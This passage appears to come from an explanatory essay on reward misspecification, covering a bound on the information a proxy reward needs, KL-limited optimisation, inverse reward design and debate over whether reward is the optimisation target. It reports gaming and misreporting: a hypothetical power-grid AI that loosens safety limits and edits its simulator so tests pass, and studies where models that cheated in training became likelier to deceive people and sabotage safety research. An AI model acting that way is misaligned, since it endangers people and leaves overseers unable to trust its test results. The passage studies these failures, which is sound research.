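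Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing the result of an ignorant policy with the result of maximising a random goal. A robot that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce a particular pattern of pixels. They assume that the random goal leads to a much worse result than the ignorant policy, set a safety threshold between the two, and call any expected result below it catastrophic.

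Let v be the threshold, and let u be the expected true reward from maximising an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the agent's chance of bringing about a given outcome if it tries, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where that chance is highest. If the agent avoids catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

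bits of information about the designer's preferences. Any message or set of human judgements that the designer uses to specify the proxy has to be at least about this long.

The formula has two factors because the agent goes down the proxy's ranking until it finds an outcome it can reach. If it can reach only one outcome in a million, the designer has to make sure that most of the top million or so are safe. The expression in square brackets is the information needed for each of these outcomes, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

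Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI system that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It also edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there may be too many others to list in advance.

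In this model, limiting the agent's capability helps. Suppose the agent maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the harmless policies

where a small λ keeps it close to policies that it could have chosen without any knowledge. The researchers prove that for any amount of information about the designer's preferences, however small, some proxy and some λ above zero lead to a better expected result than those policies alone. When λ is small, the agent only shifts its choices slightly among harmless policies, and even a crude proxy can indicate which of them are a little better. The KL penalty used with language models works in the same way, and so does stopping training early. But the theorem doesn't tell a designer how to find the right λ, and the improvement may be tiny.

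### How strong the premises are

The bound depends heavily on the values we choose. With v = 0.5 and u = one in a million, the term in square brackets is about 9 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer needs 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. That much data would be easy to store but hard to collect from human judgements.

Marklund and colleagues reach a far higher estimate by assuming that the designer must specify millions or billions of outcomes and that each takes terabytes. But the information needed for each outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and may be far less than a full description. If one in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough to identify one. The terabyte figure holds only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than that. They could be, since nearly every random sequence of camera images is noise, but a simple rule could exclude most of the noise at once.

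The basic theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. But someone who objects to a broken blue vase probably objects to a broken green one. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, and p then becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group.

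The researchers argue that this changes little, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. Their argument depends on this assumption. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one in a thousand chance of being reachable. If either all of them are reachable or none are, p stays at 0.001. If their chances are independent and the agent can produce any reachable outcome with certainty, it has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one, and the bound becomes about 630 times smaller.

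The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to what is possible in the environment. But people's preferences develop in the world they live in, and an agent could learn something about those preferences by observing how people have arranged that world.

The agent in the theorem also maximises its proxy perfectly. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then use a system with fixed parameters. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise anything, though it might behave as if it did. The theorem is therefore a warning about giving a fixed goal to a near-perfect optimiser, and how far it applies to today's models is an open question.

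### Revising rewards and treating them as evidence

The designer also doesn't have to fix the reward in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent could update it by getting feedback while it acts, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and learning from its surroundings. In their model, most of the information goes into planning for outcomes that turn out to be unreachable, so an agent that first found out what it could reach would have to ask about far fewer outcomes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also proves, under its own assumptions, that the repaired rewards are not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

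Revision works only if people understand what the agent proposes and can judge an outcome before it becomes irreversible. An operator who sees only the outage count and the test results would have no reason to correct the system that runs the power grid.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method called inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind. If R is a possible true reward function, the probability that the designer writes W is proportional to

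e^(β × true return)

where the true return is the return under R of the behaviour that W leads to in those environments, and a larger β means a more reliable designer. From this, the agent works out how likely each possible R is.

Suppose the designer wrote B = 40 with the original house in mind. The robot then takes the long route, which would also be best if the owner's true penalty were 360, so the written rewards give it little reason to rule out 360. In a house with only the short route, a robot that took B = 40 literally would deliver the parcel. But if the robot considers both penalties equally likely, delivery is worth an average of (4 − 28)/2 = −12, so it should park or ask the owner.

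The same reasoning can make an agent careful about things the designer forgot. If the original house had no cat, the designer's leaving cats out of the reward function is not evidence that the owner doesn't mind the robot walking over one. But the agent must already consider harm to cats as something a reward function might include. An agent that considers too many possibilities and always prepares for the worst may never do anything. The designer still has to choose which reward functions the agent considers and how likely each one is initially.

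### What a good reward function leaves open

A system trained on a reward function that passes every test can still learn to pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agents had a correct reward but learned to run to the end of the level. Outer alignment concerns only the objective a system is trained on, which doesn't fully determine what the system learns to pursue.

Turner argues that reward is not the optimisation target, so a trained system may not pursue what its reward function measures. In a policy gradient method, the reward only sets the direction and size of each update, so the system need not observe the reward or have any concept of it. Training strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded actions, whether or not the designer intended it. Training also can't directly reinforce something the system never tries, so an agent that has never interfered with its reward counter has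 received no reward for doing so.

The opposing view is that enough training will favour systems that do aim for reward. Wherever the score differs from what the developers intended, a system that works out how the score is calculated will earn more than one that sticks to the intended task. This advantage grows as such differences occur more often in training. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, o3 followed its beliefs about the grader more closely later in the run, which supports this view. In a benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. But neither result shows that a model values reward for its own sake.

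Experiments on cheating in training provide some evidence for Turner's side. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Rogero reports that telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this effect. The instruction changed what the models learned from cheating without making it any less rewarding. So the same reward function can lead to different behaviour in other situations, depending on the context in which the system earns the reward.

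Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a system in a safe, controlled setting, then checking the system itself before deployment. The most informative checks use situations where the intended goal and a likely alternative lead to different behaviour, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. For the delivery robot, the designer could block the usual route, move the vase or change the delivery address. If the robot still walks to the old address, the designer needs to vary the address during training rather than adjust the penalty for the vase.
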